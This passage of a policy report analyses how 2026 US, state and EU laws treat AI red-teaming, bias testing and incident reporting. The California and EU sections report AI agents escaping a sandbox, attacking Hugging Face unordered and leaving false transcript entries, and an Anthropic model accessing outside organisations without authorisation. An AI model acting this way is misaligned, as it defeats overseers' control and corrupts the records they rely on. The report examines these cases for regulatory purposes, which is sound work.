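The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics. For decades the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test", which made lenders liable for disparate impact unless they had an adequate justification. The CFPB abolished the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. A lender that uses a neutral criterion now breaks the regulation only if it designed or applied the criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or harm people on that basis.

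The CFPB argues that Congress never wrote liability for effects into the Act. Its opponents answer that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and they say the Supreme Court has read that wording to cover effects in employment law. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), two of the four plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the rule, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders find bias in their models. Both companies have a commercial interest because they expect to lose business, but spending on tests is also a fair measure of how seriously lenders take the risk.

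The new rule would make part of Massachusetts's case against Earnest harder to prove. The state alleged that each use of the college variable broke the federal Act, and nothing in the settlement suggests that Earnest chose the variable to harm Black applicants. But the state also called the practice unfair under its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB can't rewrite. As of April 2026, many state laws and the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also still imposed liability for unintended effects, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

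A rule based on intent also makes testing riskier for lenders, because a plaintiff may cite a bad result as evidence of intent if the lender kept using the model. Federal lending law protects some self-tests from disclosure, but only those that create new information, such as tests that send matched pairs of applicants to a branch. A statistical analysis of the lender's existing files, like the one New York ran on Apple Card, doesn't qualify.

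The courts may still restore the effects test. The plaintiffs in the first case, filed in Washington in May, did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

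## Laws that give test reports legal force

Massachusetts had to rely on a general consumer protection law to penalise Earnest for not testing its models. Newer AI laws cover tests and incident reports directly. Texas protects companies that find their own violations by testing. The EU requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them and answer to a regulator. California requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

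### Texas and the company that catches itself

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of uses of AI. For example, nobody may deploy a system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime, or deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. A court can't hold a company liable under it if the company discovers the violation through:

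- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial or red-team testing
- following the guidelines of state agencies
- an internal review, if the company also substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

The clause doesn't require the company to fix the violation or tell anyone about it. Under a separate rule, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the repair and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

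Suppose a company's red team finds on 1 March that a chatbot breaks the act. The company leaves it running, and the attorney general's notice arrives on 1 June. Under the repair rule, the company must act before 31 July or face a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed, plus $2,000 to $40,000 for each further day the violation continues. But the company could also argue that it isn't liable because it discovered the violation through red-teaming in March.

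On a literal reading, the company would win. A judge might resist that result, because a company that knew about a problem and did nothing would be better off than one that first heard of it from the attorney general. Courts must also interpret the act broadly to protect people from known and foreseeable risks. Until a court rules on this, companies can't be sure that finding a fault is enough to win.

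The defence may be of limited use because most of the bans depend on intent. A company doesn't break the act if its chatbot encourages suicide because of a fault, and a red team can't easily find out what its own company intended. The defence would probably help most if a company kept using a system after a bad test and the state cited this as evidence of intent.

The defence also covers only lawsuits under this act. Texas settled with Pieces under its consumer protection law, where the defence wouldn't apply, and the act doesn't prevent red-team reports from being used in other states' courts. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any limitations it knows of. The state can't collect a penalty under the act over a system that nobody has deployed, so a report like Meta's, on a chatbot the company says it never released,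 would not lead to a fine.

### Colorado's defence, gone before anyone could use it

Colorado's 2024 AI act was much broader than Texas's law. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It also offered a defence to companies that tested their systems, but on stricter terms than Texas does. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a company had to discover the violation through red-teaming, internal review or feedback it had encouraged, and then cure it. The company also had to follow a recognised risk framework and prove that it had met all these conditions.

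The defence never took effect. Colorado lawmakers had already delayed the act to June 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while a judge considered the case. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

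Rice (2026) reports in *SB 189* that the replacement bill removed the old act's duty of care, risk policies, yearly impact assessments and testing defence. The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires companies to tell people when software will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role, and that person can ask for a human review.

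| | Texas | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Repealed before it took effect | Starts January 2027 |
| Defence for finding a violation by red-teaming | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must the company also fix it? | The clause doesn't require it | Yes | Not applicable |
| Must it follow a risk framework? | Only if it relies on an internal review | Yes | Not applicable |
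| Time to repair after the state's notice | 60 days | None guaranteed | 60 days, until 2030 |

Dropping the defence made sense once lawmakers had dropped the duty attached to it. But Colorado's older discrimination laws still apply, and under the new act a court must divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A bias test could be important evidence for either of them. The new act doesn't protect a company for having run a bias test, and complying with the act is not a defence to breaking another law.

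### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the law that governs X's yearly audits, puts its heaviest testing duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the company to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The documentation matters because a regulator can ask for it later.

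The other duties in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* include notifying the Commission, reducing risks and reporting incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

The act doesn't specify how to red-team a model, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release, and in most cases hire independent evaluators. Signatories choose these evaluators themselves, as X chooses its auditors. They also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Companies that don't sign,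 such as Meta, have to show it some other way.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and it can now do more than read what companies send. It can:

1. demand documents and information from the company
2. evaluate the model itself, if that information is insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and appoint independent experts to help
3. require the company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model
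4. fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 3% is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

The second power in that list, which the European Commission's *Article 92* sets out, partly solves the problem of companies choosing their own examiners. A separate regulation, which took effect on 10 August, covers how the Commission selects its experts and how companies must give access to a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, had welcomed the draft regulation's broad rules on access because the AI Act is less specific.

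### Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

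OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. Congressman Casar and California's attorney general had the same complaint about OpenAI, but Casar had no way to punish an incomplete answer. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

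Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The Commission has a stronger argument about the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who told reporters in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission wouldn't say which versions of the models were available in the EU. A recall would have no effect on a model that only OpenAI's staff could run, so the power to inspect is probably more useful against an attack that starts inside a laboratory.

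### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face attack?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk tests and the results with each new model. The summary must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but the company need not involve any. A company can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

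Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, including its four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
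|---|---|
| Someone gets at a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Nothing close to that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
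| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The agents' conduct closely matches the law's description of a catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the attack did too little damage to meet the law's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A state lawyer could argue that the risk "materialised" once the agents escaped, however small the harm, but that would make the thresholds almost meaningless.

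Only the fourth part can apply without serious harm, and it takes several steps:

1. **Did the agents deceive OpenAI?** The attack on Hugging Face doesn't count here, because the deception must be aimed at the developer. But the outside investigators did find false entries by agents in the transcripts.
2. **Did they do it to get around controls or monitoring?** The agents certainly got around controls by breaking out of their isolated environment, but they did so by exploiting weaknesses, which isn't necessarily deception. The false entries were minor, and OpenAI says none that it observed affected its monitors' logs.
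3. **Was this outside a test designed to draw out the behaviour?** Probably. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and the agents' orders did not include deceiving OpenAI.
4. **Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk?** Hundreds of agents joining an attack nobody ordered is alarming, but OpenAI could point to the limited damage at Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that it didn't have to report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and treats the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception appears only in the fourth part, and it covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer. KQED also wrote this in the week OpenAI disclosed the attack, before anyone had published the finding about false entries.

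If the attack did count, the 15 days would have started around 20 July, when OpenAI realised what had happened, and ended on 4 August. The public wouldn't have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, with the details anonymised and combined.

A simpler definition would include any case in which a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. The Hugging Face case would then have counted on the first day, without an argument about catastrophe. California could also require companies to notify the system's owner, as it already requires them to notify people whose data hackers steal. California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't use SB 53.

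### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also penalises a company that breaks its own published framework, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this provision within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that the company had released the model without them.

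In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work by itself over long periods, which the company's tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safety report published with the model had clarified it. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

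The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have settled the meaning of its rule before the release. This is a fair criticism, because a company that can interpret its own rule on launch day can choose the interpretation that suits the launch. But if OpenAI always meant the narrower rule, it didn't break its framework.

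The law gives a company a defence for a misleading statement about risk or compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The defence doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. Ambiguous wording could therefore help OpenAI more against a claim that it misled people than against a claim that it skipped a required safeguard. The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

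The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company can easily avoid future penalties by rewriting its framework, which it may do at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that expect watchdogs to check their promises have a reason to write vaguer ones, though the published changes show which promises they dropped.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large AI developers will have to publish their safety plans. They will also have to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

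The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, had a wider definition of an incident. It covered a model acting autonomously in ways no user requested, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would have fitted that definition better than California's.

The act also creates an AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which investigated Apple Card. California, by contrast, sends incident reports to an emergency agency that mainly handles disasters. A financial regulator has more experience questioning companies about their records, but whether the new office does so will depend on its staff and budget.

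| Law | Who picks outside testers | Who sees the results | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The company | The attorney general, on demand after a complaint | $200,000 per violation that can't be fixed; $40,000 a day for continuing ones |
| EU AI Act | The company, but the Commission can appoint its own experts | The AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | The company, if it uses any | The public gets summaries; the state gets incident reports | $1 million per violation |
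| New York, RAISE Act | The company, if it uses any | The public gets safety plans; the state gets incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

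The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make the biggest change to who does the testing by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. Like bank examiners, they wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill for their next job. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face might not need internal reports to show what the company knew. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

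Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator would need test results to decide, whereas SB 53 lets a company publish its summary on launch day. But waiting until release is too late to catch an attack that starts during testing, as the one on Hugging Face did.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators could still find faults, but a company could dispute whether a fault broke any rule. The lack of binding standards is also why New Mexico did not get the monitor it proposed for Meta.

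Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, so the government couldn't bar a lax firm by refusing or revoking one. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

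The public may not see evaluators' findings even if the evaluators work for the government. If Congress makes these evaluations as secret as bank examinations, a regulator might fix more problems, but someone harmed by a model could have less evidence than New Mexico had against Meta. A bill could make more evidence available by requiring the regulator to publish each evaluation's scope, methods and main results, with only security details removed.

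### Weak tests and routine paperwork

Critics of testing defences worry that a company could run an easy test and use it to avoid liability. This is plausible, since Feffer and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the testers' instructions. The Texas defence reduces the danger because it protects a company that *discovers* a violation by testing, so a weak test that finds nothing doesn't qualify. A clean result could still help, though, because Texas courts must presume that a company took reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise.

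The bigger weakness in the Texas law is that a company may be able to find a fault, leave it unrepaired and still use the defence. Colorado's 2024 rule was better on this point because it also required the company to cure the violation. A defence that required a prompt repair, a retest and a dated record would protect honest testers without excusing companies that ignore the results.

The objection to mandatory reports is that companies will learn to fill them in without changing anything. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the attorney general. The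 first year has largely supported this prediction. A watchdog group raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the July attack became public because Hugging Face noticed it.

The main counterargument, from Brookings, is that California should start with transparency and collect evidence for stronger rules later. Publication has already had some value. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's release against the company's framework only because both the framework and the safety report were public, and SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into one the state could enforce. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, so the state has a source of information besides the company's own reports.

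But the incident reports won't provide much evidence if the law's definition of an incident leaves out most incidents. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report many of the losses of control it admitted to California's attorney general. The first yearly summary could therefore contain almost nothing and give lawmakers the impression that little had gone wrong. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions of which models and developers it covers, but this requirement doesn't extend to the definition of an incident.
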